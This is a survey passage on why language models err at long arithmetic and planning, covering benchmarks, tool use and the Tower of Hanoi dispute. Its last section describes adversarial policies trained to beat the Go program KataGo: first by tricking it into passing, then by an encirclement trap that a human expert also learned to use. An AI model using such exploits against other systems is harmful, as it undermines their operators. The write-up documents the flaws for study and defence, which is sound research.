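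The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on plain addition at all. The errors varied erratically with the length of the numbers, and Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths. When they told the model to follow one procedure and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted.

They also reduced errors in multiplication by telling the model to turn each number into a polynomial, so that 7869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, then multiply the polynomials and convert the result back into a number. The powers of x label each digit with its place, which makes the right digits easier to find. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. A change of prompt cannot add capacity to a network, so the improvement is good evidence that many of the errors came from noise.

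### Learning to multiply

Multiplication needs more information for each digit than addition does. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the method as

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k,

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋.

The terms aᵢbⱼ are called partial products. For 12 × 34, the digits from the right are a = (2, 1) and b = (4, 3):

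| Column k | Partial products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 408. When both numbers have four digits, column 3 has four partial products, and the carry into it depends on six more. The network has to gather all ten from different positions in the input.

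Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads (separate attention computations within a layer) on 80,800 such products. The numbers were written from the last digit to the first, the order in which carries are worked out. After ordinary training on questions and answers, the network got less than 1% of products entirely right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest quickly and the third-lowest later, but it never learned the other four. A network with 12 layers failed in the same way.

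They then trained the same two-layer design with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example contained the question, the written steps and the answer. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 48 + 360, with the running sum 408. In each later round of training, they removed eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The final network wrote no steps and got all 1,000 test products right.

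Because the network was small, Bai and colleagues could work out much of what it did. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each number, and the network stores information about their product at the current position. The second layer collects the products it needs from those positions. For the digit c₂, for example, it retrieves a₂b₀ from the position of b₀ and a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ from the position of b₂. The connections form a shallow tree, with digits at the bottom, partial products above them and the answer's digit at the top. The network that had failed lacked the necessary connections between distant digits. Changing an early digit of the input had too little effect on the middle digits of its answer.

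This explanation suggested a more direct repair. Bai and colleagues went back to training without written steps and added a second term to the loss, which rewarded the network for keeping track of each column's total:

L = L_answer + λ · average of (zₖ − (sₖ + rₖ₋₁))².

Here zₖ is an estimate that a simple weighted sum reads from the second layer's attention, and λ sets how much the extra term counts. For 12 × 34, the targets would be 8, 10 and 4. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. (The paper's introduction calls this perfect, but its results section gives 99%.)

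The two-layer networks that failed in these experiments therefore had enough capacity to multiply but did not learn how. They had the same design and number of weights as the networks that succeeded, and differed only in how training had set those weights. As with parity, good weights exist but ordinary training does not find them. One likely reason is that a network that has found nine of the ten partial products still cannot predict the last digit of their total much better than by guessing, so partial progress barely lowers the ordinary loss. The added term does reward partial progress, because it penalizes an estimate of 38 for a total of 40 much less than an estimate of 10.

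Larger models and more training data may help to some extent. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model with two billion weights reached 95% accuracy after training on multiplication, then stopped improving. Their own fix trains the model to predict the correct column totals, which requires a program that can already multiply.

Each written step also has to be small enough for the network to carry out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained a six-layer network with about 10.6 million weights to break 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and write down each partial product. The network got the small products and the zeros right, such as 900 × 40 = 36,000, but scored 0% on final answers to multi-digit multiplications. The format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step. The same network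 added two numbers almost perfectly, so writing a running total after each addition, as in the examples that Bai and colleagues used, might have avoided the problem.

### What wrong products look like

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) examined multiplication errors in five small models. It used 16,991 problems, from single digits up to three digits times four, and the models had to answer without any working. The explanation of addition errors based on carry potential did not hold for multiplication. For products of two-digit numbers, its predictions for Qwen3.5-2B were worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. Carry potentials are also much larger in multiplication. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 162, and the carry of 8 from the units brings it to 170, so the potential for the next digit is 17.

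Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the products right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even in 92.7% of cases, compared with 44.4% for random errors. If the correct digit was 4, the model was much more likely to write 2 or 8 than 5. In the highest columns, however, most wrong digits were off by one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than which digit it is.

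The suggestion fits what Bai and colleagues found in their successful network, which represented the even digits as the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits as the corners of another. A small disturbance within a pentagon would change the digit but not its parity. However, Bolton and colleagues did not look inside their models. The effect was also weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which showed the effect less strongly, was more accurate than Qwen3.5-2B. Earlier studies of how language models add two small numbers did examine the models' internal steps directly.

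Such errors follow patterns that can be described, but the patterns differ between models, so studying one model gives little protection against the errors of the next.

### Newer models

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures the difficulty of a multiplication problem as the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of those digits that are not zero. For 47 × 36, this is 4 × 4 = 16, and for two four-digit numbers without zeros it is 64. Accuracy fell to 50% at a difficulty of about 69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 70 for xAI's Grok 4.20, only slightly above the difficulty of multiplying two such four-digit numbers. Results were broadly similar when the same problems were given as pictures or speech. In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so most of the errors came from the calculation.

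Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a difficulty of 100. Balter and colleagues extended the test and found that its accuracy began to fall at a difficulty of about 360, on problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour on a set of problems that the others finished in minutes. This extra working probably explains much of its better accuracy.

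By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had scored 35 out of 35 on *LLM Mental Math*, which includes the nine-digit product. No model had solved that product in May 2025, but this comparison is unreliable because JavaScript had rounded the expected answer, so a correct answer would not have matched it.

*Sketchpad* (November 2026) gave current models a more demanding test. It used addition problems of five lengths, from 10 to 1,000 digits, and multiplication problems of six lengths, from 2 to 20 digits per number, with 20 problems at each length. All the models used a high level of reasoning.

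| Model | Four shorter lengths of sum | 1,000-digit sums | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78/80 | 19/20 | 120/120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79/80 | 17/20 | 120/120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78/80 | 9/20 | 120/120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77/80 | 2/20 | 120/120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50/80 | 0/20 | 99/120 |

Four of the five models multiplied 20-digit numbers without error, so language models in general can no longer be said to be unable to multiply. Their errors now occur on much longer inputs. The first three models in the table made errors only on sums of the two longest lengths. A 1,000-digit sum has about 200 close carries. If every error came from one of these, independently, Gemini 4 Argon's 9 correct answers out of 20 would imply an error rate p of about 0.4% per close carry.

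These scores come from small samples. The difference between 19 and 17 correct out of 20 could easily be due to chance, and getting all 120 products right is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.5%.

### Calculators and code

The practical remedy is to let the model use a conventional program. The model writes an expression or a few lines of code, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. According to Bolton and colleagues, commercial language models now often do this for larger calculations.

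In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy did not fall significantly below 100% as the sums got longer. It usually added the numbers with a short Python script. The remaining errors occurred when it did not use Python or copied the script's result incorrectly. Copying a 100-digit number is a long, repetitive task, like the list reversals on which Raju and Netrapalli found that models make errors.

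Developers can remove some of these remaining errors with more conventional software. They can require a tool call for every calculation above a certain size and insert the tool's output into the final answer, so that the model never has to retype it. They can also check that the number in the answer matches the one the tool returned.

To solve a word problem, a model must also turn the question into the right expression. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) studies a setup where the model writes the expression and a program evaluates it. Its 2,000 questions combine numbers of three to six digits with two to six operations, so the effect of longer numbers can be measured separately from that of more complicated expressions. The program removes the difficulty of calculating with long numbers, but the model must still write the expression correctly.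 If it writes 40 × 12 where the question calls for 40 + 12, the program will return 480 instead of 52.

Bie and colleagues accept that tools can probably fix arithmetic errors, but they doubt that correcting each weakness as people discover it will lead to reliable general-purpose systems. Tools suit arithmetic unusually well because software can recognise a sum, a correct program already exists, and the answer is easy to check. They help much less when nobody has noticed the weakness or when no conventional program can do the task.

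### Research mathematics and long sums

The same kind of system has produced advanced mathematics. Bolton and colleagues cite solutions to some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, and a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Models are not reliable at this level either. In June 2026, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four to five problems right on First Proof, a test of research mathematics.

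A language model that can prove new theorems may still fail to add long numbers, because the two tasks put different demands on it. A single wrong digit makes a 100-digit sum wrong, whereas a proof can take many routes and an author who finds a wrong step can often repair it. Most proofs also contain little long arithmetic. In people, research mathematics builds on arithmetic, so someone who can prove new theorems can almost certainly add.

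Research mathematics and arithmetic also have different standards of success. Solving an open problem once in a thousand attempts is remarkable if someone can recognise the correct attempt, but a model that adds correctly 999 times in 1,000 is still less reliable than a pocket calculator. Scientific American attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics to "clever tricks behind the scenes" rather than to a single model answering once. Checking and repeated attempts help in research, where a good answer is worth waiting for, but they help less when a system has to be right the first time.

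## Planning problems and the Tower of Hanoi

Unlike long addition, where the method fixes every step in advance, a planning problem requires a system to work out which steps to take and in what order, as well as to carry them out. Researchers have written conventional programs to solve such problems since at least the early 1970s, for tasks ranging from puzzles to elevator control and manufacturing.

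### A truck, a package and two cities

A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a set of facts. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must all hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Taking the action in state s produces the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, illustrate this with a truck that has to bring a package from Paris to London. The useful actions are:

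| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Truck in Paris, package in Paris | Package in truck | Package in Paris |
| Drive | Truck in Paris | Truck in London | Truck in Paris |
| Unload | Truck in London, package in truck | Package in London | Package in truck |

The plan is to load, drive and unload. This task has only six states, because the truck can be in two places and the package in three. With ten cities, three trucks and ten packages, there are 10³ × 13¹⁰ states, or about 140 trillion, so a planner can't simply list them all.

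Most classical planners use a heuristic, a function h that estimates how many steps remain from a state. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. If h is exact in this example, it gives 3 in the initial state, 2 after loading the package and 4 after driving off with an empty truck, so the search continues from the state with the loaded truck and never explores further from the one with the empty truck. Standard heuristics have to work for any task. The widely used FF heuristic makes a rough plan and counts its steps. The plan treats actions as if they never deleted anything, so a truck that drives to London is also still in Paris.

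A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. The search above is sound because it takes only actions whose preconditions hold, and stops only when it reaches the goal. It is complete if it eventually tries every reachable state, although in practice it may run out of time or memory first. An optimal planner also guarantees that no other plan is better by a chosen measure, such as the number of actions. Greedy search does not guarantee this, and most comparisons with language models accept any valid plan.

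### Blocksworld with the names changed

Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University began testing language models on planning in 2022. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) describes their benchmark, which relies mainly on Blocksworld, where a hand moves one block at a time to build specified stacks. In one example, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four actions are enough: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. OpenAI's GPT-4 also took red off blue and put it on the table, so its plan was valid but longer than necessary.

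The benchmark includes copies of its problems in which the actions and facts are renamed with either misleading words or random strings. This makes no difference to a planner, which uses names only as labels to match. A language model has seen words like "block" and "stack" in many texts about stacking things, and renaming removes that help. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3-era models found an optimal plan for at most 1.3% of the renamed problems.

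Larger models did better on the ordinary version but not on the disguised one. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ten models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the disguised ones. No model reached 5% on the disguised set. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back, GPT-4 solved only 10%, although language models are generally good at translating between equivalent descriptions. As with the colours in the composition tests, the labels affected the results even though the rule did not depend on them.

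OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. On 110 ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview took 40 seconds or more per problem and cost about $42 per hundred.

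Valmeekam and colleagues also changed 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal. o1-preview correctly identified 27 of them as impossible. For 54 it produced a full, necessarily wrong plan, and for the rest it returned an empty plan without explanation. On the version with random strings, it also labelled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. A complete planner can determine whether a plan exists by trying every reachable state. This matters when someone wants to rule out any plan, for instance to check whether an attacker has any route into a computer network.

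Results in mid-2025 were similar on a wider set of problems than these small puzzles. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from five domains. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, solved 63.4%. They did well at stacking blocks and running elevators, and badly at mixing drinks with a limited set of glasses and at tidying a house with a short-armed robot. Fast Downward failed on two problems, both from the house-tidying domain.

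### The reversal in 2025 and 2026

Corrêa and colleagues tested models released up to early 2026 and found that the newest had caught up. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The tasks were far larger than the earlier ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the formal description of the task and had one attempt, without tools. A conventional program called VAL then checked every plan step by step.

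The three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 of the 360. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had both won parts of the competition, solved 227 and 234. Among the language models, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, but GPT-5 solved 205 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. When random strings replaced all the names in the tasks, GPT-4.1's score fell to zero, GPT-5's to 152 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's only to 231.

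| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
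| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini led by 11 tasks overall, but the results differed greatly between domains. Scorpion Maidu solved almost twice as many planetary rover tasks as Gemini, and it also led on elevators, box pushing and, with the ordinary names, deliveries. Someone who knew in advance which of the three planners was best for each domain could have solved 253 tasks with them, more than Gemini did.

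The models did best where the same short pattern of actions solves every task. In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and uses each spanner on one nut at the far end. The difficulty is that it can't go back for a spanner it has left behind. The FF heuristic doesn't account for this because it ignores deleted facts, so the agent counts as still being everywhere it has been. LAMA, which relies partly on that heuristic, solved 15 of the 45 tasks. A model that has found the strategy of picking up enough spanners on the way only has to write out the plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used a similarly simple strategy, putting every block on the table and then building the stacks.

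Memory may have helped Gemini even when the names were scrambled. In its written reasoning, it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example identifying a grid with pushable objects as Sokoban. It never recognised the other four domains. But with scrambled names it solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it did not, so recognition cannot account for most of its success. It also wrote much more reasoning when the names were scrambled, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

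The planners needed far fewer computing resources. They ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds. The language model DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time, even where they solve as many tasks. Still, the planners and language models were not held to the same resource limits, and the planners might have solved more tasks with more than 8 gigabytes of memory.

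Language models also don't guarantee that their plans are valid or that they will find a plan when one exists. Discarding every plan that VAL rejects ensures that the system outputs only valid plans, and checking is easy because VAL only has to follow a plan, not find one. But no checker can make the system complete, because a model's failure to produce a valid plan in ten attempts doesn't show that none exists. Classical planners also keep a clear advantage when the plan has to be optimal, which Corrêa and colleagues did not test.

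### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, between the early failures and these results, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which newspapers widely took as evidence that reasoning models cannot reason. The researchers tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of N disks on the first of three pegs. The goal is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

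A written program for this takes a few lines. To move N disks, it moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the N − 1 back on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, then

M(N) = 2·M(N − 1) + 1, which gives M(N) = 2ᴺ − 1.

Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The program calls itself on smaller and smaller stacks and never has to search.

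The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, handled small towers well. Their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Their reasoning grew longer as disks were added, but near the point of collapse it began to shorten, although the models had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm into the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models have limited ability to follow logical steps and may be close to a fundamental barrier.

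Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. One of his objections was that a full solution for thirteen disks exceeds the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. A move takes about 10 tokens, so twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000. Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before that limit, but argued that models cut their answers short before reaching it, and cited an output that broke off with a remark about not making the list too long.

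A more damaging objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross in a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. A complete planner would have shown these cases to be unsolvable by trying every reachable state.

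Lawsen also asked several models for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 each wrote a short Lua function that solved the fifteen-disk puzzle, with very high accuracy and in fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for precise figures, but the result is easy to believe because correct programs for this puzzle are common on the internet.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings and the towers of more than twelve disks from a revised version of their paper, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that the first wrong move usually comes early. With eight disks, it came at about move 40 of 255, long before any limit on output length could matter. On the river crossing, the models failed even with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

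Shojaee and colleagues also responded to the argument that long answers fail because small risks add up. Language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, so an unlucky pick could spoil a long answer. They therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which always picks the most probable token. The model solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, whereas it had solved 18.2% of them with random picks.

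This rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate because the most probable token, which the model picks at temperature zero, can be wrong. A constant risk per move doesn't fit the results. If the risk were 1 in 40, as the early errors at eight disks suggest, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that version almost perfectly. The risk per move seems to grow with the size of the puzzle, much as the risk per digit seems to grow in long sums.

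The experiment with the algorithm in the prompt covered two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and one in which red and blue checkers swap sides. It is less convincing for the checkers puzzle. The prompt for the Tower of Hanoi contained the recursive procedure above, which leads straight to the solution, but the prompt for the checkers puzzle contained a search procedure that tries moves and backs up when they fail. Following the search procedure exactly can take far more work than carrying out the solution itself, so a failure on that puzzle is weak evidence about whether a model can carry out simple instructions.

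In a July 2025 replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the objection about length directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

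The replication supported Lawsen on the river crossing. The puzzle is solvable for any number of pairs if the boat holds at least four people. If the boat holds k people, and k is less than four, the puzzle is solvable for up to 2k − 1 pairs. Within those limits, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved cases with as many as 100 pairs. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, where the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. The hardest cases for it were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

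The larger cases are easier because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeating until everyone is across. Every actor travels with their own agent, so the rule about agents is never broken. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. A boat for three forces pairs to split up, and with five pairs very few sequences work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a language model.

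Much of the disagreement was about what counts as "reasoning". The models could write a correct procedure but could not reliably carry it out without running code, so both sides had evidence. Shojaee and colleagues compared letting a model write code to letting a student use software in an integration exam meant to test understanding. The comparison is fair if the aim is to study the model, but someone who needs the disks moved is better off asking for the program and running it.

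The results also apply to models from the first half of 2025. In later tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, longer than the solution for ten disks. Answers of more than a thousand steps are therefore no longer out of reach, but GPT-5 might still fail to solve the tower, because the plan was for an elevator, where the order of the passengers matters much less than the order of the disks does in the tower.

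### Letting the model help the planner

A language model can also write part of a conventional planner. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes a planner in which the model writes the heuristic and an ordinary search algorithm uses it to find a plan. For each domain, the model receives the same prompt 25 times, containing the formal description, two sample tasks and example heuristics from other domains, and writes a heuristic in Python each time. A program then tests all 25 heuristics on training tasks and keeps the one that solves the most.

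With DeepSeek-R1, 8.5% of the candidates crashed on every training task. A bad heuristic slows the search but cannot make it return a wrong plan, because the search still checks preconditions and the goal. A heuristic could make the search miss a solution by marking a solvable state as hopeless, so the prompt specifies finite estimates for all solvable states.

The heuristics are short enough to read. The one for Blocksworld adds 1 for each block in the goal that is in the wrong place, plus 2 for every block on top of it. A misplaced block under two others therefore adds 5. The total can overestimate the number of moves, but greedy search uses it only to rank states.

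Corrêa and colleagues tested the heuristics on 720 tasks from the same eight domains of the 2023 competition. They used Pyperplan, a simple planner written for teaching, and compared the results with those of established heuristics:

| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan | 120 |
| FF | Pyperplan | 243 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |
| Best of six standard heuristics | Fast Downward | 324 |
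| Learned from training tasks by an earlier statistical method | Fast Downward | 371 |

Fast Downward is written in C++ and runs much faster than Pyperplan, so the comparison favours the six standard heuristics. Each solved 30 of the 90 Spanner tasks, as did Pyperplan without any heuristic. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic solved 70. It matches each loose nut with the nearest spanner still available and adds a large penalty if a nut has none, so the search avoids plans that leave needed spanners behind. But on the floor-painting tasks the model's heuristic solved 4 and FF solved 10, and on some elevator tasks its plans ran to 1,500 steps, while FF's never exceeded 800.

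DeepSeek-R1 solved 52% of the tasks using heuristics, compared with 44% when it wrote whole plans for the 360 newer tasks. The two sets of tasks are not identical, but they have the same distribution of sizes. The costs differ more than the scores, because writing plans requires a long run of the model for every task, while a heuristic can be reused across its whole domain. All the experiments with heuristics cost about $7 in total.

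*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the idea to tasks with numerical quantities. In many cases the system matched the best numeric planners. Its heuristics are ordinary Rust code, so people can inspect, debug and test them.

Other hybrids let the model take part in the search or propose plans. Yu, Tang and colleagues (*Inspire or Predict?*, 2025) break a large task into smaller ones, give these to the planner Fast Downward and use a language model only when the planner runs out of time. The model then either picks a promising action or predicts a state that the plan should pass through, and predicting states worked better. In a simpler arrangement, the model proposes complete plans until a checker accepts one. Valmeekam and colleagues cite earlier tests in which this solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems and 70% of a set of logistics problems,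 with models much weaker than today's.

A model can also write the task description. People rarely state their problems in a formal language, and writing a description by hand takes time and training. The model turns a request in ordinary English into facts, actions and a goal, and a classical planner finds the plan. Corrêa and colleagues describe a related method in which the model writes the code that computes the result of each action and checks whether the goal has been reached. The search is sound and complete if this code is correct. When the code was incorrect, a person had to intervene.

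That condition is harder to check than a plan. If the model leaves out a truck's one-package limit, the planner will return a plan that loads two packages, and VAL will accept it, because both programs work from the same faulty description.

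## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple encirclement

Programs that play the board game Go combine search with estimates, as classical planners do. A planner searches until it reaches the goal, but a Go program can rarely search to the end of the game, so a wrong estimate can make it lose.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A short routine counts a group's liberties exactly:

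1. Mark one stone of the group.
2. Look at every neighbour of each marked stone. Mark it if it is an unmarked stone of the same colour, and add it to the set of liberties if it is empty.
3. When there is nothing left to mark, count the set.

Suppose eight stones form a ring around one empty point, with nothing else nearby. They have 12 liberties outside the ring and 1 inside, so 13 in all. Four of the stones touch the inner point, so adding up each stone's empty neighbours would count that point four times and give 16. The routine gets 13 because a set contains each point only once, and the marks stop it from going round the ring forever. Judging whether a group is safe is harder, because it depends on how both players continue.

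### How KataGo combines a network with search

David Wu introduced the Go program KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo's network has two main outputs, a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). The program learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy to match the moves that rank highest in KataGo's search, and the value to predict who wins.

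The search is a conventional algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position per visit. On the way down the tree, at KataGo's own turns, it follows the move c with the highest score

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after c, P(c) is the policy's probability for c, n(c) is the number of positions examined after c, N is the number examined from the current position onwards, and α is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and N is 101. A move with V = 0.6, P = 0.5 and n = 60 scores 0.68, and a move with V = 0.5, P = 0.1 and n = 2 scores 0.83. The search therefore examines the second move next, although its average value is lower so far. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move with the highest n.

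Other parts of KataGo are also conventional code, including the part that enforces the rules and the routines that give the network extra inputs. These inputs mark, for example, stones with one, two or three liberties and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long diagonal chase in which each side has only one move to continue. Go networks are bad at judging ladders, and Wu solved this with a routine that works them out. An attack on KataGo therefore tests the network and the conventional parts together.

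### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a network solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. Its search resembled KataGo's, except that it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

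The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by inducing KataGo to pass while behind. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but KataGo lost by about 86. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer affect the result. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 test games.

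They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 128 visits per move. At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

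Although the adversary beats KataGo, which beats any amateur, it plays poorly against other opponents. It reached only a novice's rank in more than 2,300 games on a public server, and it lost to one of the researchers, a beginner at Go.

The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group until its own stones form a closed loop, which the adversary then surrounds from outside and captures. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, the adversary set up the small group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

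Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same server, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, which it had never trained against. Pelrine could adapt the method to a new opponent, and other people have since used it against several more programs.

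### What goes wrong inside the network

To test whether the loop itself caused the error, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the loop without altering any group's liberties or the best next moves, and it changed the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, which is good evidence that the error depends on the closed shape.

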